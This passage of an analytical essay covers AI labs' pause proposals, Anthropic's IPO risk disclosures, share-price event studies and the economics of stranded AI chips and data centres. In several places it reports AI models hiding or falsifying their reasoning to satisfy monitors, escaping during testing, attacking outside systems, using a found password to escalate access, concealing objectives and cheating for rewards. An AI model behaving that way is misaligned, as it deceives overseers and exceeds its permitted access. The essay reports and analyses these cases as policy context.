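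Anthropic made this admission nine days before it listed its shares, when bad news could have cost it a lot of money. But it may have had little choice, because METR's conclusions were public and a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for leaving out something important. The February revision had also reduced the consequences of the admission. Under the original policy, Anthropic had promised to pause if it crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. By November, it could say that it had met a threshold without being committed to pause.

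This makes the February decision harder to judge. A strict rule gives a company a reason to stop when the evidence is bad, but also a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. A looser rule makes honesty easier and stopping less likely. Anthropic's record in 2026 fits that trade-off, though one company's record can't show that the rule change caused its later frankness.

### Employees who doubt that the models are safe

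*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described arguments inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

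Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought the executives no longer understood how serious the problem was. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

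A July petition is better evidence of how common these fears are, which two dozen anonymous sources can't show. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition, which urged the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development.

Many of these people stood to become rich. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each. Large financial stakes evidently didn't stop many well-paid people from believing in the danger. Those who had already sold shares may have found it easier to speak because they had less to lose, but nobody has compared them with colleagues who hadn't sold any.

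AI company executives have themselves warned of danger, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they are out of touch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" about AI that improves itself, and Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Any disagreement between staff and management is probably about how to respond to the danger.

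Companies are also considering whether to keep their strongest models for their own use. They would lose sales, but they might keep their lead because they could still use the models to do research and build better products. Much of the danger would remain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased models, and the September escape happened during testing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Likewise, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 protected customers but did nothing by itself about what the model might do inside OpenAI.

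### Why the labs ask to slow down together

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Anthropic would take only the first step alone, immediately giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that "pacing" didn't mean halting training, and argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

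OpenAI was moving in the same direction. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause if rival labs would join, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui cites. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

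A lab has good reasons to want its competitors to slow down too. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab would be better off if all of them slowed down but worse off if it slowed alone. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might also prevent labs from agreeing to stop. Amodei acknowledged this problem and asked for government support.

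Sceptics think Anthropic's warnings fit its commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies might preserve its lead. The New Republic notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion seventeen days after Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers in January.

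The funding round shows that the warning didn't frighten investors, but not that it attracted them. Karpf's argument also has a gap, because even if every lab slowed down, Anthropic would lose some of the growth its investors were paying for, and that loss was the largest cost of a halt. A company that cared only about its share price might prefer to keep racing while it was ahead.

The proposals alone reveal little, as an example with two imaginary labs shows. The first lab values a joint slowdown at 6 and a race at 3. The second values a joint slowdown at 2 and a race at 5. Both value slowing alone at 0. If neither lab makes a proposal, there is a 20% chance that public pressure forces it to slow alone. Proposing a joint limit removes that pressure, so even the second lab has a reason to propose one.

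By staying quiet, the second lab can expect 80% of 5, or 4. If it makes the proposal and the chance of an agreement is *p*, it can expect

**2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 3*p***

This is more than 4 whenever *p* is below one third. So a lab that doesn't want a slowdown will still propose one if it thinks an agreement is unlikely. The first lab will propose one whatever the odds. The two differ in whether they try to make an agreement more likely, for instance by letting others check what they are doing or supporting laws that would bind them.

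By that test, the labs look at least partly sincere. Anthropic let evaluators in before its competitors had to do the same, and rivals are more likely to accept a limit if somebody can verify it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with compulsory audits and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and said that Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. OpenAI promised to work on shared standards "with or without government support". The redactions count against the labs, because a rival can't check a limit if the relevant evidence is secret.

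In the November essay, Amodei also ruled out a pause. He called it infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise is difficult to enforce because it depends on a belief that money may affect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

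OpenAI's two pauses weaken the claim that a lab can't slow down alone. In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this was impossible without regulation. Six months later, OpenAI slowed down alone and still launched a very popular model within weeks. A lab may be unable to halt alone for a year or more, but that doesn't excuse companies from every shorter delay.

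### An argument about how to measure a limit

Labs can't agree on a limit without a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's suggestion, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. Its perplexity is

**perplexity = 1 ÷ (the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next)**

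If a model gives one correct word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean of these probabilities is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4. Its perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so labs could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they had shown that they could control it.

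Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. He also expected a perplexity limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could stop improving its model's text prediction just short of the limit, then use rewards to make the model much better at solving problems.

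This objection is serious because reinforcement learning also teaches models to cheat for a higher score, one of the two technical problems that Mills's article describes. A limit on perplexity could leave the labs with models that are just as capable and harder to trust, so Kaplan's reply doesn't look like a pretext. But while the two companies discuss how to measure a limit, neither has to obey one, and each can keep training without having refused to slow down. Adopting a rough limit now and correcting it later would be a better sign of urgency, though a badly chosen limit could do harm in the meantime.

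### From weeks to years

OpenAI's pauses were short, and it continued to sell its products throughout.

| | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold for longer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, safety research and sales |
| OpenAI, September to October | 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
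| Amodei's proposal | Enough to gain "an extra year or two" | Nothing completely, but capabilities would improve more slowly | Training and sales |
| A lasting halt | Years | All frontier training | Sales of existing models |

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. Their cost to OpenAI is unknown, but Anthropic's research gives a rough comparison. It might use up to $52 billion of computing capacity over a year, and leaving that much idle for 25 days would waste about $3.6 billion. OpenAI, however, stopped only part of its research.

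OpenAI's new monitoring could take up more of its computing than the two pauses did. Even if both pauses had stopped every computer the company has, they would have taken 7% of its computing for the year. Monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so it would take more than 7% if it covered just over a third of the total, and OpenAI will need that extra computing every year. A company that wanted only to impress the public could have chosen a measure that required less computing.

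A halt of a year or more would be a different kind of sacrifice, and neither company has yet given up anything on that scale. Customers hardly notice a two-week gap between models, but after a year many of them, and some of the staff, might have moved to a competitor. Anthropic could probably pay its bills for that long, but its shareholders would lose the growth they had paid for.

OpenAI's managers could also approve a pause and expect it to end soon, because the problems had obvious fixes. Engineers could close the gap in the filters, isolate the test systems better and start again. Mills's sources say researchers haven't found a technical way to control the most advanced models, which is a harder problem. If they are right, a company that stopped for this reason couldn't tell its investors when it would start again.

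## What investors were told about danger and how share prices moved, September to December 2026

A company going public has to tell investors what could go wrong just when it most wants them to pay a high price. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. Seven weeks earlier, some of its researchers had described the danger of AI much more plainly than the prospectus did.

### What the researchers said

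Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years working on the early training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also says that many executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

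Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), kept his job and publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to Fortune (2026), and he put the chance above 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He thought the risk from current models was low and worried about future systems that could improve themselves, a caveat that State of AI includes but many headlines left out.

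### What Anthropic told investors

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the prospectus's main sentence on extinction. In it, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without appropriate safeguards.

| | Hubinger, September | Anthropic's sentence, October |
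|---|---|---|
| Who believes it | "We" | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns |
| Probability | Above 10% within ten years | None given |
| Source of the danger | Future systems that improve themselves | Advanced systems without appropriate safeguards |
| Readiness | No plan yet for superintelligence | Not mentioned |

The condition about safeguards makes the biggest difference, because an investor could accept Anthropic's sentence and conclude that a careful company has little to worry about. Hubinger had said that Anthropic had no plan for the systems he feared. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic conceded that its existing safeguards "are incomplete" and might fail. That is less reassuring, but a gap in today's safeguards sounds easier to fix than the lack of a plan.

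Anthropic didn't conceal that its staff were worried. Investors could also find a public estimate from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The company was more specific about how its models behave. It disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, the model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to avoid oversight.

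It also warned that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it. These passages are arguably more alarming than the sentence about extinction because they concern Anthropic's own systems and the tests it uses to evaluate them.

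Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic accident might be too large for any single insurer, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it complicates Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance, which would need government backing if private insurers can't cover the largest accidents.

The length of a risk section is a poor measure of candour, though journalists made much of the length of Anthropic's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills puts the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words, and according to Mills no company in modern history had warned of existential risks before Anthropic.

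Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic described harms to the public only as possible costs to itself. He wants a second document about the harms to everyone else. He runs a register of AI harms that such a document could draw on, so he has a stake in the proposal, but he is right that a prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors. It would hardly need to mention an accident that hurt thousands of people but cost Anthropic very little.

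### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tries to sound like a normal company with an unusually grand mission. He also thinks it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

He is right about the grammar of the sentence on extinction. But Anthropic also warned, without attributing the concern to anyone else, that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". An investor who read the whole section would almost certainly see that the company considered its product dangerous, but might not realize how likely some of its staff thought a catastrophe was.

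Anthropic's business plan is better support for Mowshowitz's view. He reads its core as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Hubinger had described such systems in September as the main source of danger, but in October, on Mowshowitz's reading, the company needed them to compete.

The evidence is mixed on how willing Anthropic is to put safety ahead of commercial advantage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company says it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, even though this could weaken its competitive position. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) quotes a September draft in which Anthropic called a "continuous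 and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". The article adds that the draft didn't disclose how much the company spent on safety research.

Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. If that share held for the roughly $6.5 billion it spent on research computing in the first half of the year, the company spent about $400 million on computing for safety in those six months, not counting salaries. Investors could see from such a figure what Anthropic was already spending on safety, but not how much profit it would give up in an emergency.

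If Mowshowitz is correct, Anthropic understated its good intentions, whereas companies are usually suspected of exaggerating theirs. It presumably did so because investors pay less for a company that plans to sacrifice profit. If Anthropic later withholds a model, shareholders who bought in expectation of steady releases will be angrier, and the directors will have a harder time telling them that they were warned.

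### Why the law favours long warnings

Securities law pushes companies towards disclosure. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits a material fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

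A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, American courts consider both its probability and the size of its effect. Hubinger's estimate matters a great deal by that standard, since a 10% chance of losing everything would reduce the value of a company otherwise worth $1.5 trillion by $150 billion. Exxon won its case in New York partly because the judge thought no reasonable investor would act on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away, but Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years.

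His statement also made it riskier for Anthropic to say nothing. State of AI pointed out in September that if the company underplayed the danger, its own head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. But a frank account would give hostile lawyers and politicians a document to quote. Anthropic evidently shared this worry, because it warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes.

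A lawsuit over hidden danger is a small threat to a company's owners compared with a large fall in the share price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press (November 2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Those shares were about 5% of the company. Suppose Anthropic had hidden evidence of danger, and the shares fell 40% below the offer price when the evidence came out. Buyers in the offering could claim up to about $33 a share, or $32.5 billion in total, while the fall would cost all the shareholders together about $600 billion. Owners who expected an honest prospectus to cause that fall immediately might prefer to keep quiet and risk the lawsuit.

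Directors and bankers have more reason to insist on disclosure, because they can be personally liable and most of them own much less of the company. They can also protect themselves easily with a broad warning that AI might be catastrophic, which reveals nothing investors haven't read in the newspapers and makes a later claim of deception harder to win. Such a warning is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe or would do. The account of a model using a stolen password is more informative, because it describes a specific incident and couldn't have been copied from another company's prospectus.

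### How an event study works

If shareholders sue after a price fall, the company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused part of it. Expert witnesses often estimate that part with an event study, a method economists also use to measure how investors respond to news. It compares what a share did with what it would probably have done without the news:

**expected return = a + b × return of the market**

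**abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

Researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the share's returns over an earlier period, often several months. Investors call *b* beta, and it measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.5 and the market falls by 2%, the share's expected return is −3%. If the share falls by 5% instead, its abnormal return is −2%, which is the part the news might explain.

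Researchers also have to choose an event window, the period over which they add up abnormal returns. A one-day window can miss trades by investors who react slowly or who heard the news early. A two-week window includes those trades, but it also includes the effects of unrelated events, which economists call confounding news and which no formula can remove. Researchers then compare the result with the share's usual daily movements, because a 2% move means little for a share that often moves by 2% for no obvious reason.

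### The Monday after the call for a slowdown

Amodei published his call to slow AI development on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman supported it before the markets reopened. This timing suits an event study because investors could first respond on Monday morning.

The S&P 500 fell by 0.48% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) lists the changes in several chip companies' share prices at the close. The simplest version of the method sets *a* to zero and *b* to one, so the expected return equals the market's return.

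| | Change at the close | Approximate abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.3% | −2.8% |
| AMD | −4% | −3.5% |
| Micron and Sandisk | About −5% each | About −4.5% each |
| All technology companies in the index | −1.7% | −1.2% |
| All communication services companies in the index | +2.8% | +3.3% |

Chip shares usually move more than the market, so setting *b* to one probably exaggerates their abnormal returns. If Nvidia's *b* were 2, its expected return would be about −1% and its abnormal return −2.3%.

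Some of the biggest buyers of chips were up by late morning. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports gains of almost 2% for Alphabet, 1.6% for Microsoft and about 1.4% for Meta, and a 1.6% loss for Amazon. Morning prices don't belong in the table because the market was still recovering from a sharp early fall (dpa-AFX, *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower*, 2026). AMD, for example, was down by at least 5% in the morning and ended the day down 4%. But the communication services group, which includes Alphabet and Meta, closed strongly, which suggests that both kept their gains.

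Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown in AI progress might help the companies that buy chips and hurt those that sell them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and collect the income from the ones they have, which would raise their cash flow, as happened at Amazon when it stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia would lose the orders. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought spending might not fall at all, since Meta and others could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

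If Luria is right, heavy spending on data centres doesn't necessarily give a company a reason to deny that AI is dangerous. A company that keeps spending only because its rivals do might welcome a rule that made them all stop. Its suppliers would have far more reason to resist such a rule. Luria's view doesn't fully explain the fall in Amazon's share price, and neither does Amazon's stake in Anthropic, since Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic.

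### Why one day proves little

Investors had other news to consider on 14 September. Oil prices were rising after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline. The interest rate on 30-year American government debt reached 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday. Higher interest rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including many AI companies.

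The gap between chipmakers and their customers is better evidence than the chipmakers' fall, because oil and interest rates affected both groups. It isn't conclusive, since chip shares may be more sensitive to interest rates.

Altman confirmed that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by 13%, far more than those of any chipmaker in the table. Investors may have been reacting to the delayed listing as much as to the call for a slowdown.

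Using the S&P 500 as the benchmark also hides part of any effect. AI companies make up so much of the index that a fall in their shares lowers the index too, so subtracting the index's fall removes some of the response the study is meant to measure. An index without AI companies would work better, but one that otherwise behaves like Nvidia would be harder to find.

If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, which is a guess, ordinary noise alone would produce an abnormal return of −2.8% or worse about one day in 12.

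Looking at a longer period doesn't settle whether investors reacted to Amodei. On Tuesday 15 September the S&P 500 fell by another 0.52% and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell by 0.84%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026). That might be a delayed reaction to Amodei, but by then banks were agreeing that the Federal Reserve would raise rates, and 24/7 Wall St. attributes the falls to this.

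Even a perfectly measured response would reflect both how much a slowdown would cost and how likely investors thought it was. If the call for a slowdown caused all of Nvidia's 2.8% fall, and a real slowdown would cut the company's value by 40%, then investors raised their estimate of the probability of a slowdown by only seven percentage points. They had reasons to doubt that one would happen. Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown on Sunday, and Luria pointed out that no lab had announced a moratorium on training. A small fall in the share price is therefore compatible with a very large loss if a slowdown happened.

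### Anthropic's first week on the market

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November and closed 17% above the offer price, at about $97. On Tuesday 24 November they fell below $83. Axios reported the same day that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The timing alone does not show that investors sold because of the reported danger.

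But the fall began before the market opened, and its cause was unclear. An event study is also of little use, because Anthropic's shares had traded for only three full days, far too few to estimate how they normally move with the market or how much they vary from day to day. Only about 5% of the company had been sold in the offering, and when few shares are available, a small number of buyers or sellers can move the price a lot.

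Trading stayed volatile, as Thomas Terrats wrote in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, December 2026). By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). If the report about employees frightened investors, either the fear passed within ten days or other news outweighed it.

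Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on AI's capabilities on 30 November, in the middle of this recovery. Few people would say their proposal caused the rise in Anthropic's shares, and timing alone is no better evidence that the Axios report caused the earlier fall.

### Does danger sell?

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe raise AI companies' valuations. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that saying AI could end humanity makes it seem extremely powerful, and therefore worth a huge share of society's money. He also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise argues that such warnings can advertise the technology's power.

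Investors seemed relaxed about the warnings. On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) called the potential for an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Yet chip shares fell four days later, when the heads of the same labs asked for a slowdown. Investors may care little about danger itself but a good deal about restrictions. If so, a warning could help a company's valuation as long as nobody expects it to lead to restrictions. This would explain why the two events seemed to have such different effects, but one resignation and one day of trading are thin evidence for it.

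The prospectus is evidence against the theory that Anthropic's executives talk about extinction to raise the company's share price. If they thought such talk had that effect, they should have put it prominently in the document they used to sell the shares. In Mowshowitz's reading, they gave it little prominence. This isn't decisive, because lawyers have a lot of influence over a prospectus. A milder version of the theory, in which Anthropic profits from its reputation for safety, fits better. Ortutay notes that the company uses this reputation to attract business customers, and Anthropic told investors that it expected the market to reward trustworthy AI.

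In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies to the stronger version and to the related theory that companies want regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. He argues first that experts with no stake in the big labs are just as worried. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

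Alexander also argues that the labs' leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped competing developers could be made to cooperate on safety. That year Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Finally, Alexander argues that a plot to boost share prices by predicting extinction would be "incredibly dumb".

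Some of the experts he cites are less independent than he suggests. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, worked for Google until he resigned in 2023. The survey also doesn't compare researchers who own shares in AI companies with those who don't, so it can't show that the two groups are equally worried. Still, the critics need to explain why so many people with nothing to sell give the same warning, and why Amodei gave it years before Anthropic existed.

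Alexander's evidence is about whether warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still be good for business. Coxon gained nothing from Anthropic's valuation when he resigned, but his post, which had more than 115 million views by the next day, might have impressed some investors. A record of early concern also doesn't show how money affects someone's later decisions. Amodei can't have been protecting an AI fortune in 2013, but by November 2026 he had billions of dollars at stake, even after pledging to give away most of his shares, and he had to judge whether Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to train.

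## How far AI assets resemble stranded oil and coal

Amodei's fortune is in shares, which rise and fall with investors' expectations. Much of the other money in AI has gone into chips, buildings and power plants, which are useful whatever investors think. Oil that has to stay in the ground earns its owner nothing, but a chip barred from training new models can still run old ones. The size of the loss therefore depends on which activities a company or government stops.

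A training halt requires companies to stop frontier training but lets them keep selling the models they have. A withdrawal requires them to take existing models off the market. A computing cap is a permanent government limit on the total computing power that AI companies may run. The table gives the likely effects if each rule applied to the whole industry.

| | Training halt | Withdrawal | Computing cap |
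|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Move to serving customers, at lower rents | Move to weaker models, at lower rents | Existing chips may gain value |
| **Buildings** | Mostly stay in use | Stay in use if weaker models remain legal | Unfinished ones lose most of their value |
| **Power plants and grid connections** | Mostly stay in use | Some lose their customer | Those meant for new sites need other customers |
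| **Supply contracts** | Labs can probably pay for a year | Labs may run out of cash | Current ones continue, and some future ones may lapse |
| **Shares** | Labs and chipmakers lose expected growth | Labs lose current income too | Chipmakers lose most |

### What a used chip is worth

Companies eventually move most AI chips to different work anyway. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that a chip can train large models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more years.

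The discount for older chips has varied a lot. In December 2025 Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from more than $8 at its peak. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* concluded that this barely covered the cost of running it. But by 7 September 2026 the rent had risen to $3.28, up 22% in a month, because companies couldn't get enough new chips (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). That was about half the rent of the newer B200.

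Even older chips found customers. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, signed a contract for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, that runs into 2029. The company had earlier re-rented a batch of H100 chips at 95% of the original price.

Owners who sell their chips get a worse deal. According to *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) by Standard Mobile Company, which deals in used equipment, A100 chips that cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2023 were selling for $2,800 to $4,500 in April 2026, roughly 70% less. A buyer also needs a building, power and cooling, which are included in the price a renter pays.

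### If frontier training stops

If Anthropic alone stopped training, it would first try to use the spare chips to serve customers. Serving them took less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), so customer use would have to grow about 3.7-fold to fill the spare chips. At the rate revenue grew in the third quarter, that would take around ten months, though growth would probably slow without new models.

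Another lab might take over the capacity sooner, if the contracts allowed it. SpaceX already rents Anthropic part of the data centres where SpaceX trains its own models, according to the prospectus Willison quotes. A lab can also use spare computing for safety work, which brings in no revenue. OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it slowed its training in August, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

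If every lab stopped, they would all be looking for other uses at once. Princeton CITP made a similar point about old chips, that the likely sellers and the likely buyers are mostly the same companies. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

**new rent ÷ old rent = (chips in other work before ÷ chips in other work after)^(1 ÷ e)**

Here *e* is the percentage by which demand grows when rents fall by 1%. Suppose frontier training uses 30 of every 100 AI chips. If every lab stops, the number of chips doing other work rises from 70 to 100, so rents fall by 30% if *e* is 1 and by 16% if *e* is 2. If only one lab stops, freeing five chips, rents fall by 7% or 3% respectively.

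A joint halt is worse for a company that owns chips than a halt by one lab. That lab's shareholders, however, would do worse if it stopped alone, because it would lose customers to its rivals. Companies that rent chips to labs may therefore prefer the labs to slow down separately, even if the labs want to do it together.

Buildings would lose less value than chips. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic leases data-centre space early and chooses the chips later, so that a building can take whatever chips are available when it is finished. Some buildings would therefore have no chips on order when a halt came, and the tenant could fill them more slowly or with cheaper equipment.

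### If companies withdraw their models

The American government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June kept them off the market for 19 days. It stranded no equipment, because the interruption was short and the same chips could run Anthropic's other models.

If every advanced model were withdrawn for a long time, customers would move to weaker ones, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, the cheapest open-weight model with a given test score completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. The older A100 chip ran one such open-weight model more cheaply than the H100 did. Ornn sells data about chip rental, and it says it hasn't shown that open-weight models caused the high demand for A100s. Still, chip owners could keep many of their customers while the labs lost theirs.

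The labs would still owe their suppliers. Without revenue, Anthropic could probably pay for one year but not two, and then its lenders would start to lose money. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt behind Anthropic's leased chips, so it also has a large stake in whether Anthropic can keep selling its models.

### If governments cap computing power

A cap on total computing looks most like a carbon budget, but it could make existing assets more valuable. If governments froze the total at its present level, anyone who wanted more computing would have to rent it from existing owners, who could charge more, much as a limit on taxi licences raises their price. A cap below the present level would leave some chips idle, probably the oldest.

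Chipmakers would suffer most. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing, the total doubles every year, and chips last five years. Doubling the total requires chipmakers to sell at least 100 units in the next year. Under a freeze, they would eventually sell only about 20 a year, to replace chips that wear out, so their sales would fall by at least 80%.

A limit on the size of a single training run would cost owners much less, because they could still use their chips for smaller jobs. Yardeni Research, quoted by Fortune (2025), describes networks that link unused chips in homes, offices and universities. These networks can be slower than a single data centre, but they could put idle chips to use. They would also make the limit harder to enforce.

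Without the data centres, the power plants and lines planned for them would need other customers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down*, Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School said that long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances and new power plants could serve other customers if there was demand. Much of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary. Utilities might then ask households to pay for it, unless the data centres had agreed to exit fees.

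Some of Anthropic's later payments might never fall due. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of the company's commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or come with a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027. If a cap deterred lenders from financing a supplier's unfinished data centre, Anthropic might never have to pay for it.

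### Compared with oil and coal

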